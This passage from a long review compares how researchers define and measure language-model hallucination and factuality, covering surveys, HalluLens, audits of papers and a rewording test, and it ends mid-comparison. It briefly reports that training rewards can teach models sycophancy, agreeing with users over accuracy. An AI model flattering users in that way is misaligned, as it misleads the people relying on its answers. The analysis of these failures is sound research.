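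Jang and colleagues tested four of Huang's five subtypes. They defined the fifth, instruction inconsistency, but reported no results for it. Their systems answered medical exam questions, answered questions about hospital discharge notes, and looked for unsupported statements in discharge summaries. A judge model split each explanation into atomic claims and labelled them. To validate the judge, two of the three authors annotated claims without seeing its labels: 150 for factuality, 100 for contextual inconsistency, and 100 pairs for logical inconsistency.

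The judge agreed with the two annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, and somewhat better on factuality and contextual inconsistency. It agreed with them least on logical inconsistency, and Jang's team advise caution about those results. This is a little surprising, since logical inconsistency seems to need the least outside knowledge to judge. But medical statements often conflict only under an assumption about timing or dosage, which may make them harder to judge than a contradiction like $2x = 8$ and $x = 3$.

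Jang's team measured only factuality on the exam questions and only faithfulness on the other two tasks, so nobody had to answer the hardest question, which is whether an error is one of factuality or faithfulness. Their agreement figures show whether people can recognise one kind of error when asked to look for it, but not whether they would sort a mixture of both kinds in the same way.

For factuality, the team replaced Huang's definitions with a procedure that checked each claim against the supplied material and a collection of 346,691 medical passages. A claim was a contradiction if either source refuted it, and a fabrication if neither could support or refute it. This procedure is workable, but a larger collection could change the label of a claim from fabrication to contradiction or supported, even if the model stayed the same.

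The two subtypes sometimes moved in opposite directions. When three copies of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash answered as specialists and a fourth combined their answers, contradictions fell from 5.6 to 4.9 per cent of claims, while fabrications rose from 14.7 to 17.4 per cent. These shifts are small and come from a single run, but a combined score would have hidden them.

Kappas are available for two datasets that define their own hallucination types. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), an Arabic dataset, experts labelled answers and reviewers checked the labels. Kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer contained a hallucination, 0.86 for its broad type and 0.80 for its fine type. Checking existing labels may have raised all three figures. For *HalluVerse25* (2025), two native speakers per language sorted hallucinations by type after 45 minutes of training. Their kappas were 0.75 for English, 0.72 for Arabic and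 0.81 for Turkish, even though they saw each altered sentence next to the original.

Neither result applies directly to Huang's categories, because the error types differ. HalluTruthQA-4K, for instance, has separate types for mismatched citations and over-specific additions. Its figures still suggest that people agree more readily on whether there is an error than on its type.

### Changes in later surveys

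Huang's two types quickly became standard. By August 2024, *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* reported that the various taxonomies generally reduced to factuality and faithfulness. Later surveys mostly keep these headings but change what they cover, sometimes apparently by accident.

Alansari and Luqman repeat all five subtypes with new examples, several of which don't fit. In their example of logical inconsistency, a model answers "50" when asked for 5 + 5 × 5. The correct answer is 30, but the model shows no reasoning that "50" could be inconsistent with. For context inconsistency, a passage says that Leonardo da Vinci painted the *Mona Lisa*, and the model dates the painting to the 17th century. That is false, but the quoted passage gives no date, so a reader needs to know when Leonardo lived to spot the conflict. Their example of fabrication is a claim that someone called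 Sarah Collins travelled to Mars. They explain that nobody has done so, which makes the claim a contradiction rather than a fabrication.

In *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Manuel Cossio presents the older division alongside Huang's and says the two often overlap. He uses the same sentence, a claim that the FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine, to illustrate both intrinsic and faithfulness hallucination. He also shortens the passage in the Nile example to say only that the river originates in central Africa, so the answer about mountain ranges now adds to the passage rather than contradicting it. He labels Zhang's switch from Silver to Stern a "nonsensical response", although his category for logical inconsistencies includes conflicting statements within one answer.

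Cossio's longer list adds types based on subject or consequence, such as temporal disorientation and ethical violations. Cossio classifies the false claim that Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize in 2016 as temporal disorientation, but it is also a factual error. Such labels may help readers see what a model tends to get wrong, but they can't replace a division based on what to check the output against.

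Yang and colleagues keep Huang's factuality subtypes almost unchanged but divide faithfulness differently. "Input confliction" is a conflict with the instruction or query, "context fabrication" goes beyond the supplied examples or retrieved documents, and "preceding generation inconsistency" is a conflict with the model's own earlier text. The last is Zhang's context conflict under a clearer name. There is no separate logical subtype for text models, so the wrong last step in the equation would presumably also count as preceding generation inconsistency. The Nile summary doesn't clearly fit any subtype, because it contradicts a document and the definitions cover only going beyond one. Yang's team also describe Huang's survey as attributing hallucination to intrinsic, model-driven factors and extrinsic, knowledge-driven ones, but Huang's team don't divide either the types or the causes that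 way.

Li and colleagues depart furthest from Huang. They make logical inconsistency a third main type and define hallucination through a set $F(q)$ of acceptable responses to a query $q$. A response $r$ is a hallucination whenever

$$r \notin F(q).$$

This makes every unacceptable answer a hallucination, including the incomplete one about Biden. They concede that, taken literally, the formula also counts a correct answer as a hallucination if its wording differs from every response in the set.

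They also add "procedural hallucination", in which every statement is true but nothing in the training data supports it. They reason that a model that is right by luck can't be relied on next time. But their formula requires that no single training example support the statement, so a model that correctly combined facts from two documents would seem to be hallucinating too.

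## Factuality and stored knowledge as a separate subject

Zhang et al. and Huang et al. count factual errors as one kind of hallucination. Other surveys focus on factual knowledge instead, covering what a model has learned, why it sometimes fails to use that knowledge, and what happens when the world changes after training. *HalluLens* separates hallucination from factuality most sharply.

### Three surveys of factuality

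Cunxiang Wang, Xiaoze Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models*, define factuality as a model's ability to produce content that follows the facts, including common sense, general world knowledge and specialist knowledge. They judge what is factual by reliable sources such as dictionaries, Wikipedia or textbooks. They consider only clear and undisputed facts, and disregard small errors in the sources.

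They say that surveys of hallucination often overlook specialist knowledge and outdated information, so they emphasize both. In one example, BloombergGPT, a model built for finance, correctly names Philippe Donnet as chief executive of the insurer Assicurazioni Generali, while the general-purpose GPT-NeoX gives three other names. In another, a user asks when Russia attacked Kyiv, and ChatGPT replies that Russia had not done so as of September 2021, its last update.

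They list the Kyiv reply as a factual error caused by outdated information. But the reply is true for the date it gives. Its fault is that it doesn't help someone who wants to know about 2022.

The survey also distinguishes several reasons why a model may not produce a fact. The training text may not have covered the subject, or may have mentioned the fact too rarely for the model to retain it. ChatGPT failed some questions written from Wikipedia pages, even though its training data included Wikipedia. Later training can erase a fact the model once had. A model may also have a fact but be unable to use it. One model correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

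Cunxiang Wang and colleagues distinguish factuality from hallucination in a table of four combinations. If a user asks for a story about a rabbit and a wolf and gets one about a rabbit and a dog, the output is hallucinated but not factually wrong. The table lists "I don't know" as non-factual but not hallucinated. It puts the answer "Neil Armstrong" in the same category when the question is who landed on the Moon with Apollo 11, because that answer is incomplete.

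These labels are hard to reconcile with the survey's abstract, which defines the factuality issue as the probability that a model produces content inconsistent with established facts. "I don't know" doesn't contradict any established fact. The label makes sense only if factuality means having and using knowledge, so the survey seems to use the word in two senses. The table also counts "Paris, which is known for the Eiffel Tower" as a hallucination if the user asked only for the capital of France. Under that rule, most helpful answers would contain a hallucination.

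They leave out most work on summarisation, partly because the article being summarised may itself be wrong. They also cover only undisputed facts, which excludes questions on which experts disagree.

In a survey presented at the EMNLP conference in 2024, Yuxia Wang and colleagues adopt this definition of factuality and distinguish it from trustworthiness, which also covers safety, fairness and privacy. They add a cause of factual error that has little to do with missing knowledge. Annotators who rate answers during training tend to reward the ones they like over the accurate ones, which can teach a model to agree with users, a tendency called sycophancy. The survey discusses retrieval under each stage of development rather than in a separate section.

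They distinguish hallucination from factuality less clearly than they intended. They describe hallucinations as baseless or untruthful content, but factuality was supposed to cover untruthful content.

*Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models* (Augenstein, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) focuses more on how false output affects society. Its 18 authors include staff of the fact-checking organisations Full Fact and Pagella Politica. Fact-checkers can correct a false claim that circulates publicly, but they don't see the claims a chatbot makes in private conversations. A user who has had good answers on one topic may also trust the model on another that its training data barely covered.

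They discuss some of the questions that Cunxiang Wang and colleagues exclude. In one expert evaluation, ChatGPT gave a definite answer about dialysis for lithium poisoning, although there is no full medical consensus on it. But when they discuss truthfulness, they group nonsensical, incoherent and factually wrong output together and do not ask whether the model lacked the fact or failed to recall it.

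*HalluLens* cites the 2024 journal version of this paper as stressing the difference between factuality and hallucination. The 2023 preprint gives that reading little support, since it says factually false statements are "known as hallucinations". It criticizes the word for encouraging people to think of a program as a person.

### What a model stores and what it can recall

Several later surveys deal with stored knowledge itself. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts language models, which hold facts in their weights and recover them by calculation, with databases of explicit records. Cunxiang Wang and colleagues describe experiments that trace many facts to the feed-forward layers. These layers compare their input with stored patterns and add up the values attached to the patterns that match. The experiments mainly concerned single facts, and in 2023 it was still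 unclear how a model connects facts with one another.

*Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how tests of stored knowledge have developed. Researchers began by asking questions without supplying documents, then tried to locate and edit individual facts, and then checked whether related answers changed too. If someone edits a model so that it names Dulce as the mother of Afonso II, its answer about his maternal grandmother should also change. *Learning to Remember* (2026) uses "parametric memory" more broadly than most, including temporary caches that may last only one session. It describes parametric memory as less transparent than external storage and harder to edit safely.

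The most exact definitions are in *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024). It represents a fact $k$ by the set $Q_k$ of all question-and-answer pairs that express it. A tester can try only a sample $\hat{Q}_k$ of these. A model with parameters $\theta$ passes on a pair $(q,a)$ if it gives the correct answer a high enough probability:

$$P_\theta(a \mid q) > \epsilon$$

This gives four types of knowledge:

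- *Prompt-agnostic known*: the model passes on every question in the sample.
- *Prompt-sensitive known*: the model fails some questions in the sample, but passes on at least one possible wording.
- *Model-specific unknown*: people know the fact, but the model fails on every wording.
- *Model-agnostic unknown*: nobody knows the answer, so $Q_k$ is empty.

A model has prompt-sensitive knowledge if it names Dulce when asked for Afonso's mother but fails when asked whose son he was. Hallucination surveys would record only that one answer was right and the other wrong. A better question can recover prompt-sensitive knowledge, but not a fact the model never stored (a model-specific unknown). The survey therefore links factuality hallucinations mainly to model-specific unknowns, and errors caused by misleading context to prompt-sensitive knowledge.

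Because the scheme classifies facts rather than outputs, it has no category for a summary that misreports its article, and it treats ignorance and mistaken belief alike. A model that assigns a high probability to Urraca under every wording gets the same label as one that spreads its probability over twenty queens, although only the second shows any sign of uncertainty. The formal definitions also contain a slip. They draw all four types from the set of things humans know, so the last type, things nobody knows, should be empty.

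Recall also depends on how the training text stated a fact. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) points out that models trained on "A is B" do not automatically answer "B is A". For example, a model that can name Tom Cruise's mother may fail to name her son when given her name. The paper adds that models reliably recall only facts that appeared in varied forms in their training data.

Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, tried to measure the gap between storage and recall. They used OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public, and wrote multiple-choice questions about names that occur either very often or only once in that text. For the rare names, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activations scored 84 per cent, while the model's own answers scored 54 per cent. This gap, which narrowed in larger models, suggests that some wrong answers come from failed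 recall. It does not show how many facts the model holds but cannot produce, because the two scores measure different tasks.

### The argument in *HalluLens*

Bang and colleagues, a team from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, published *HalluLens* in April 2025. They argue for separating hallucination from factuality roughly as follows:

1. Hallucination means being unfaithful to a source, as in the 2022 survey by Ji and colleagues.
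2. A model that answers without a document still relies on something, namely what it met in training. Its sources are therefore the user's input and the training data.
3. Factuality is agreement with the world. Judging it takes an authority outside the model, which can be hard to define and sometimes controversial.
4. The two standards disagree about some answers, since output can match its sources and be false, or depart from them and be true.
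5. The two problems need different remedies.

These surveys conclude that a factual error is a hallucination only if it also departs from the input or the training data, and that factual errors and hallucinations need separate tests.

Bang and colleagues' main example is a question about the latest Summer Olympics. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 answers that they took place in Tokyo in 2021. By December 2024 this is wrong, because Paris has hosted the Games since, but it agrees with the training data. Bang and colleagues therefore call it a failure of factuality, not a hallucination. Answering Cape Town, which has never hosted the Games, would be an extrinsic hallucination. A model's description of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that the team invented, is also an extrinsic hallucination, because no training text could have supported it.

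The argument depends mostly on the second premise. It is appealing because it means a model isn't blamed for not knowing about events it could not have learned about. Someone who comes back from a year on a remote island and names last year's prime minister is out of date, not hallucinating.

A model cannot consult its training data when it answers. In *HalluLens*, Bang and colleagues say that the standard for hallucination can be defined "internally with respect to the model". However, a developer could delete every training document after training, and the model would still give the same answers. Only what the model retained from those documents is internal to it, and the work on stored knowledge shows how incomplete that is. A model that was trained on a fact once and cannot recall it may be no more able to answer correctly than one that was never trained on it. *HalluLens* counts a wrong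 answer from the first model as a hallucination because the model should have absorbed the fact, which is a judgement about the quality of training more than about faithfulness.

*HalluLens*, which shares the authors Bang, Ji and Fung with the 2022 survey, presents its categories as aligned with the original ones. Yet it criticises Huang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues for bringing in world knowledge, although the 2022 survey did much the same for question answering.

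### A common falsehood, an unseen truth and an outdated fact

The table applies three definitions to answers that a model gives without a document. Where a source does not discuss a case, the verdict follows from that source's definitions.

| Answer | Bang and colleagues | Cunxiang Wang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A falsehood that is common in the training data | Factual error, no hallucination | Factual error | Factual contradiction |
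| A true statement that the training data does not contain | Extrinsic hallucination, if absence counts as inconsistency | Correct | No hallucination |
| A statement that was true at training time and is now false | Factual error, no hallucination | Factual error (outdated information) | Factual contradiction |
| A description of an invented bookshop | Extrinsic hallucination | Factual error and hallucination | Factual fabrication |

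In *HalluLens*, Bang and colleagues do not count a claim as a hallucination if *any* part of the training data supports it. This standard is easy to meet when the data contains trillions of words, including jokes, fiction and conspiracy sites. For example, many web pages have repeated the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, so a model that repeats it has not hallucinated under this definition. Other pages correct the myth, so a model that says the opposite has not hallucinated either.

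The classification makes no difference to users, who are misled either way, but it helps developers identify what went wrong. The model reproduced its training text accurately, and the text was wrong. For this reason, Bang and colleagues treat TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, as a test of factuality.

True statements that are absent from the training data are a bigger problem for the definition. Output that is "not consistent with" the training data could contradict the data or merely lack support in it. The bookshop example requires the second reading, because no training document says that Storyhouse does not exist. Suppose somebody opens a bookshop of that name in Hong Kong after training, with the collection the model described. The description is then true, but it is still a hallucination because the model guessed.

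That verdict is defensible for a lucky guess, but implausible if the model correctly multiplies two seven-digit numbers whose product appears nowhere in the training data. The sensible fix is to count whatever follows from the data as consistent with it, but *HalluLens* does not say whether its definition does so.

Models sometimes answer questions about unseen facts correctly. Ye and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions about events after OLMo 2's release, and the largest model got about 44 per cent right. They had first removed every question that any of their models could answer without the options, so the rest were unusually hard. They attribute success on unseen facts largely to guessing or accidental exposure. A factuality score would include all these correct answers, although the lucky guesses would be hallucinations under the *HalluLens* definition.

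The Olympics answer is the best case for the separation, since its only problem is that it is out of date. Even so, how to classify it depends on what information the model had. Training data that ends in September 2023 would contain many announcements that the next Summer Games were due in Paris in July 2024. If the user's input also includes today's date, December 2024, then "Tokyo" fits badly with the training data and the date taken together. "Tokyo, as of my last update" would avoid this problem, but by the logic of the Kyiv example, Cunxiang Wang and colleagues would still list it as a factual error.

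### Training data that outsiders cannot see

An obvious objection to *HalluLens* is that outsiders usually cannot apply its standard, because few companies publish their training data. Bang and colleagues argue that authorities on facts are hard to define and sometimes controversial. Some facts are easy to check, however, such as where the Olympics took place.

The researchers use Wikipedia to represent material that a model should know. To represent material that it cannot know, they invent things, such as a bookshop, and check that no real one has the same name. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* notes that questions about invented things measure failure to abstain and do not directly identify fabricated statements.

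Wikipedia is a reasonable sample of what a model has seen, but a poor guide to how far that material extends. In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini generate roughly a million encyclopedia articles without retrieval. Wikipedia covered only 56.7 per cent of the subjects in a random sample. An automatic judge found evidence for 68.4 per cent of the claims and against 1.2 per cent, and could not settle the remaining 30.5 per cent. Saeed and Razniewski note that the unsettled claims could be obscure knowledge or plausible inventions.

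Some claims that Wikipedia leaves unresolved are certainly knowledge. In one article about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four of the ten claims and left six unresolved, but other selected websites supported five of those six. A test that consulted only Wikipedia would count those five against the model, although the websites may well have been in its training data. *HalluLens* reduces this risk by asking for long answers only about subjects with well-connected Wikipedia pages.

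A more basic limitation is that the stand-ins cannot show that hallucination and factuality differ, because they use cases where the two standards agree. A wrong answer to a question about a Wikipedia page is normally both false and contrary to the training data, and a description of an invented bookshop is both false and unsupported by that data. The stand-ins leave out the cases that motivated the separation, such as the outdated Olympics answer and the popular myth. In practice, they make *HalluLens* a test of factual accuracy, restricted to things that a model ought to know or ought to decline. Such a test is useful but doesn't need a new definition of hallucination. Bang and colleagues come close to conceding this when they say that some factuality tests could serve as tests of extrinsic hallucination if researchers also measured refusals.

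A more direct reply is to study models with public training data, as Ye and colleagues did. Their largest model answered 80 to 83 per cent of questions about text it had trained on, compared with the 44 per cent for later events. A computer can search all the training text for a name, but somebody still has to decide whether the passages containing it support a particular claim. And most people use models whose training data is private.

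### Abstention or retrieval

The separation is most clearly useful when choosing a remedy. Bang and colleagues point out that a model that declines to answer when uncertain will hallucinate less but will not know more facts. Retrieval can supply the missing facts.

Neither abstention nor retrieval works for every error. Abstention is right for the invented bookshop, since there is nothing to find. A search may help by returning no results, but only if the model's output then includes this. For the Olympics, abstention is unlikely to help. The training data consistently supports Tokyo, so the model may not be uncertain, and a refusal would still leave the user without the answer. Retrieval can supply the correct answer, Paris. For the myth about the Great Wall, abstention fails for a similar reason, and retrieval helps only if the search returns a page that corrects the myth rather than repeats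 it.

A fact that the model has stored but fails to recall is an intermediate case. Abstaining avoids the error but leaves the stored fact unused. Retrieving the fact from an external source works, and rewording the question may also work if the model's recall depends on the wording.

The two remedies also have different drawbacks. In *HalluLens*'s tests of models from 2024, the model that hallucinated least when it answered also refused 57 per cent of questions about Wikipedia material. A hospital might accept that refusal rate, but few people would keep using a search engine that refused so often.

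Retrieval can replace one kind of error with another. In an example from Cunxiang Wang and colleagues, a user asks for the wife of Gerard I, Count of Guelders. The search returns a page about Gerard III, who married Margaretha of Brabant, and the model answers with her name. A wrong name given without the page would have been a failure of stored knowledge, but here the model misread its input, which *HalluLens* calls an intrinsic hallucination.

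The model must also follow the document when it contradicts stored knowledge. The studies that Cunxiang Wang and colleagues review differ on how often models do this. Some found that larger models tend to keep to their stored knowledge. A later one, which included ChatGPT and GPT-4, found that models were receptive to outside evidence if it was coherent and convincing. If a model retrieves a report on the Paris Games and still answers "Tokyo", the same outdated answer now contradicts its input, which makes it a hallucination under the *HalluLens* definition.

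## How consistently researchers use the word hallucination

People read surveys partly for their definitions, so survey writers have to supply them. Ordinary research papers are under less pressure to define their terms, and three teams have read large numbers of these papers to find out how researchers use the word hallucination.

### Three audits

*An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP* (Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues, 2024) reviews papers published up to April 2024 in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing papers. The search found 164 papers, of which 103 dealt with hallucination in some depth. Only 44 of those 103 defined the word, and their definitions used 31 different combinations of attributes, such as fluent, confident, factually wrong or unfaithful to the input.

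Of the 103 papers, 87 measured hallucination, and at least 43 of those did so without defining it. Together, the 87 papers used 25 different statistical metrics and 18 purpose-built datasets or models.

In the papers that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues reviewed, researchers more often left the word "hallucination" undefined than invented a meaning for it. Fifty-nine papers gave no definition, and 29 of the 44 that did define the word used an existing framework. The review describes all the papers other than these 29 as defining the word loosely or devising a new definition, but most of those papers don't define it.

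*Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* covers only studies in which people judged the output. It screened 12,418 papers from 2019 to 2024, found 731 that mentioned both hallucination and human evaluation, and checked the 150 that used these terms most. This left 64 evaluations, nearly half of them of summaries. Most of the 64 checked the output against the source, and seven checked it against outside knowledge. In 11, it was unclear what the annotators checked the output against.

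Some of the definitions would be hard to apply. In one set of instructions, any incorrect "stuff" scores 1 and "gibberish also gets this". Of the evaluations, 27 give no figure for agreement between annotators and only two report low agreement, possibly because teams with poor agreement left it out. The reviewers did not measure their own agreement either. Each paper had one reviewer, and two reviewers later rechecked all the entries.

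Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, examined the 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 36 use the word for any factual error, 32 only for confident or plausible errors, 19 for output unfaithful to a source, and 4 for output that contradicts itself.

| Audit | Sample | Without a definition |
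|---|---|---|
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | 103 papers, up to April 2024 | 59 |
| *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* | 64 human evaluations, 2019–2024 | 5 |
| Kim and colleagues | 91 papers, 2021–2025 | No such category |

The last column varies partly because the audits differ on what counts as a definition. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* recorded even vague statements, and researchers who hire annotators have to tell them something about what to look for. Kim et al. put every paper into one of four groups. The samples also overlap. All three include, for example, Cao et al.'s paper on true additions to summaries.

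The four groups don't fit every paper. Kim and colleagues list *HalluLens* among those that call any factual error a hallucination, although Bang and colleagues wrote it largely to argue that not every factual error is one. None of the groups covers a definition based on training data. Kim and colleagues don't report how many people sorted the papers or how often they agreed.

Their main complaint is that researchers mix up hallucination and uncertainty. They count only 23 per cent of papers as treating the two as distinct, including papers that mention the distinction without acting on it. That figure excludes four papers that make the distinction but define hallucination as unfaithfulness or inconsistency. In the appendix's paper-by-paper list, 15 of the 91 papers define hallucination as confident error and at least acknowledge the distinction.

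Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers before showing them any hypothesis. All but one said hallucination and uncertainty should be kept apart, but only four said their own work did so. The sample is small, and there is no figure for how many authors declined to answer. Still, this gap between opinion and practice is fairly credible, because most of these researchers admitted a fault in their own papers.

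### Asking again in other words

Kim and colleagues propose defining hallucination as a wrong answer given without any expression of uncertainty. They divide hallucinations by whether the model can give the right answer when asked differently.

Suppose a model says that Urraca was the mother of Afonso II. The tester repeats the question in up to 30 other wordings, with several instructions (such as "Return a concise answer only") and five settings for how the software picks tokens. None of these should add a hint. Let $c$ range over the original prompt and all the alternatives. A question that the model did not answer correctly at first then gets one of three labels:

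- *Semantic illusion*, if $\exists c: \text{correct}(c)$. The model names Dulce at least once.
- *Expressed uncertainty*, if $\forall c: \neg\text{correct}(c)$ and $\exists c: \text{uncertain}(c)$. The model never names Dulce, but at least once says that it doesn't know or isn't sure.
- *Confabulation*, if $\forall c: \neg\text{correct}(c) \wedge \neg\text{uncertain}(c)$. The model gives a wrong name every time and never hedges.

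Semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations, but expressed uncertainty doesn't. These categories are meant to help choose a remedy. A semantic illusion suggests that the model has the relevant knowledge but uses it only with some prompts, so rewording the prompt may help. A confabulation probably calls for outside information or more training. Kim's team looked for checks of whether rewording would help in the 31 audited papers that treat hallucination as a confident or factual error and either distinguish it from uncertainty or use uncertainty as a sign of it. Of the 14 that concluded that new knowledge was necessary, most had never made this check.

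The test is affordable. Labels based on about ten rewordings agreed well with labels based on all 30, with a kappa of about 0.8.

The team applied it to two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using short factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The table shows the distribution of the questions that the models first failed, with ten rewordings.

| Instructions | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
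|---|---|---|---|
| Three that ask only for an answer | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| The same three, plus one that permits "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

When a prompt allowed the models to express uncertainty, they did so in most of the cases that had looked like confabulation. This suggests that their confidence on these questions depended a lot on how the tester asked.

Another problem is that the labels apply to questions rather than to the individual answers users see. If a model first names Urraca without hesitation and hedges only under another prompt, the question is labeled expressed uncertainty, although the user got a confident falsehood. Conversely, if a model first says "I don't know" and later names Dulce, the question is labeled semantic illusion and the model counts as hallucinating, although its first reply contained no false claim.

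### Fourteen methods tested again

Kim and colleagues then used the same questions to test 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They gave the methods only the original prompt, not the rewordings or the labels.

Methods based on estimates of the model's uncertainty corrected about 30 per cent of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 2 to 4 per cent of the confabulations. Methods that use outside knowledge corrected about 20 per cent of confabulations. They too corrected semantic illusions more often than confabulations, and they help only if the outside knowledge contains the missing fact.

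Some of this gap follows from how the team sorted the questions. They classed a question as a confabulation if the model failed it on every attempt, so the model is likely to fail it again. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods didn't use the other attempts, and that the gap also appears for methods that don't reword anything. Both points are true, but the questions were still selected for repeated failure, so the model will probably do worse on them even when a method doesn't use the earlier attempts.

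The miss rate of uncertainty-based detectors depended on whether the prompt allowed the model to answer "I don't know". When it didn't, they missed confabulations and semantic illusions about equally often (34 and 36 per cent). When it did, they missed half of the remaining confabulations, in which the model still asserted something false despite being invited to decline. These remaining confabulations made up only 4 per cent of the failed questions. Detectors that read the model's internal activations were best at detecting confabulations, and those that look for hedging in the text were worst.

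The team claims that hallucination detectors mainly detect expressed uncertainty, which isn't hallucination by the team's definition. On a scale from 0 to 1, the seven uncertainty-based detectors gave these questions an average score of 0.61 without the extra instruction and 0.57 with it. Confabulations averaged 0.54 without the instruction and 0.42 with it.

The labels undermine this claim. Adding the instruction that permits "I don't know" increased the share of expressed uncertainty from 2 to 32 per cent, and almost all of the increase came from questions previously labelled as confabulations. Those questions must have drawn confident wrong answers to the original prompt, which is the only one the detectors received. A detector that flags such an answer has found a hallucination by Kim's own definition, yet the team count it as a failure. The comparison is fairer without the extra instruction,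 but it then rests on 2 per cent of the failed questions, and the scores varied between detectors by far more than the difference between 0.61 and 0.54.

Labelling each answer as well as each question would fix this. Until someone does, the correction results are the more reliable part of the study.

### Lucky guesses

A single correct answer is enough to make a question a semantic illusion, and a model can get one by luck. Suppose a model has no idea who Afonso's mother was and picks at random from twenty queens, so that each attempt has a chance $p = 0.05$ of being right. With $n$ independent attempts,

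$$P(\text{at least one correct}) = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

This gives 40 per cent for ten attempts and 79 per cent for thirty, so a tester who asked thirty times would usually conclude that the model had contained the fact all along.

A model tends to repeat the same wrong name, so real attempts are not independent and a correct answer by luck is less likely. But the full design has at least 450 attempts per question, because it combines 30 rewordings with at least three instructions and five settings.

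The appendices to Kim and colleagues' paper don't settle the matter. They do check whether the rewordings leak information, by comparing the probability of the correct answer $A$ given a rewording $V$ with its probability given the original question $Q$:

$$\Delta I = \log P(A \mid V) - \log P(A \mid Q)$$

The difference is close to zero for both semantic illusions and confabulations, so the rewordings don't seem to contain hints. But the model could still guess correctly without a hint. There is no estimate of how often guessing alone would succeed, and the prompt for eliciting answers calls for the model's "best guess".

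The median scores give the team some support. On the median semantic-illusion question, Gemma answered 17 per cent of rewordings correctly and Llama 13 per cent, or about five and four out of 30. A model guessing among twenty queens would get four or more right only about 6 per cent of the time, so luck at that rate doesn't explain the typical case. It could still explain many of the questions below the median, and guessing is easier when there are fewer plausible answers, as when a question asks for the decade of an event.

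To get a baseline, the team could run the same procedure on events from after a model's training, which the model cannot know about, and count how many are classed as semantic illusions. OLMo 2 still gave some right answers to Ye and colleagues' questions about such events. The team could also require a minimum share of correct answers instead of just one.

Kim and colleagues call the confabulation rate an upper bound on inaccessible knowledge, because extra rewordings can only move questions out of the confabulation class. But if some of those moves are lucky guesses, the true amount of missing knowledge could be higher. The rate also excludes questions classed as expressed uncertainty, where no prompt produced the right answer either. With the extra instruction, the confabulation rate was 4 per cent, but 36 per cent of the failed questions never got a correct answer.

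Even real knowledge in a model may be hard to use. If a model answers a question correctly for five of 30 wordings, someone who doesn't already know the answer cannot tell which five responses are right, and the most common answer may well be wrong.

The results come from two models with 8 and 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards; three others were used only to check how many rewordings are enough. Larger models usually store more facts, so their proportions would probably differ. All the questions were closed-book (the model had no document to consult) and had one short answer, so the scheme hasn't been tried on unfaithful summaries or on long answers that mix right and wrong claims.

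### Fabrication, confabulation or hallucination

Some researchers want to drop the word hallucination, mostly because it suggests that models perceive things. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues add that the metaphor may stigmatise people with mental illness by linking their symptoms to faulty software, and that it may cause confusion in medicine, where doctors already use the word to describe a symptom.

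They also asked practitioners for a better term, in a survey with 171 usable responses, mostly from academics. Just over 54 per cent preferred hallucination or had no alternative. Of the remaining responses, 40.46 per cent named *fabrication*, the most popular alternative. Kim and colleagues cite this as 40.46 per cent of researchers preferring fabrication, but the wording suggests that the figure covers only the remaining responses, in which case it would be about 18 per cent of all respondents.

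Unlike "hallucination", the word "fabrication" doesn't imply that a model perceives anything. One respondent liked it for that reason, because "hallucination" makes a program seem human. But people who fabricate evidence usually mean to deceive, so the word wrongly implies that a model does too.

*Confabulation* avoids both problems. Neurologists use it for false memories that patients produce to fill gaps, without meaning to deceive. The term fits the answer about Urraca quite well, but it fits a summary that misreports the article in front of the model less well, because nothing is missing from memory there. The harsher term *bullshit* has also been proposed, on the grounds that models are indifferent to truth.

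Kim and colleagues keep hallucination as the general term because they think confabulation is too narrow. Clinically, confabulation refers to errors from missing or inaccessible memories, so they reserve the word for errors on questions that the model always gets wrong. Their reason is sensible, but their usage means readers now have to check which sense of confabulation a paper intends.

Kim and colleagues' other term, "semantic illusion", comes from a psychology experiment. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know it was Noah. Kim and colleagues draw the comparison because these people fail to apply what they know. But the error comes from a false name in the question, and replacing Moses with Noah changes the question's meaning, whereas Kim's test allows only rewordings that preserve meaning. "Illusion" also describes perception,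 so it won't satisfy anyone who objects to "hallucination" for that reason.

The best argument for keeping the word "hallucination" is that a new word wouldn't settle what to check the output against. Someone counting "fabrications" in a summary would still have to decide whether to count a true statement that isn't in the source. One respondent in Narayanan Venkit's survey made the more practical suggestion of using "inconsistency" when a model departs from its instructions or context, and keeping "hallucination" for factual errors. That would at least separate two kinds of error that Huang and colleagues put under one heading.

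### Comparing published rates

Researchers could count different errors and each publish the result as a hallucination rate. For example, a program's summary of a hospital record might leave out an allergy and add the generic name of a drug, which is correct but not in the record. One evaluation in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* counts missing or incorrect information that could lead to errors in treatment, which would include the missing allergy but not the drug name. Another counts any stretch of text with no counterpart in the input, which would include only the drug name. Someone checking only whether the statements in the summary are true would find no error.

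The treatment of uncertainty can even reverse a ranking. Imagine that two models each answer 100 questions.

| | Correct | Wrong, stated as fact | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Model B | 45 | 15 | 40 |

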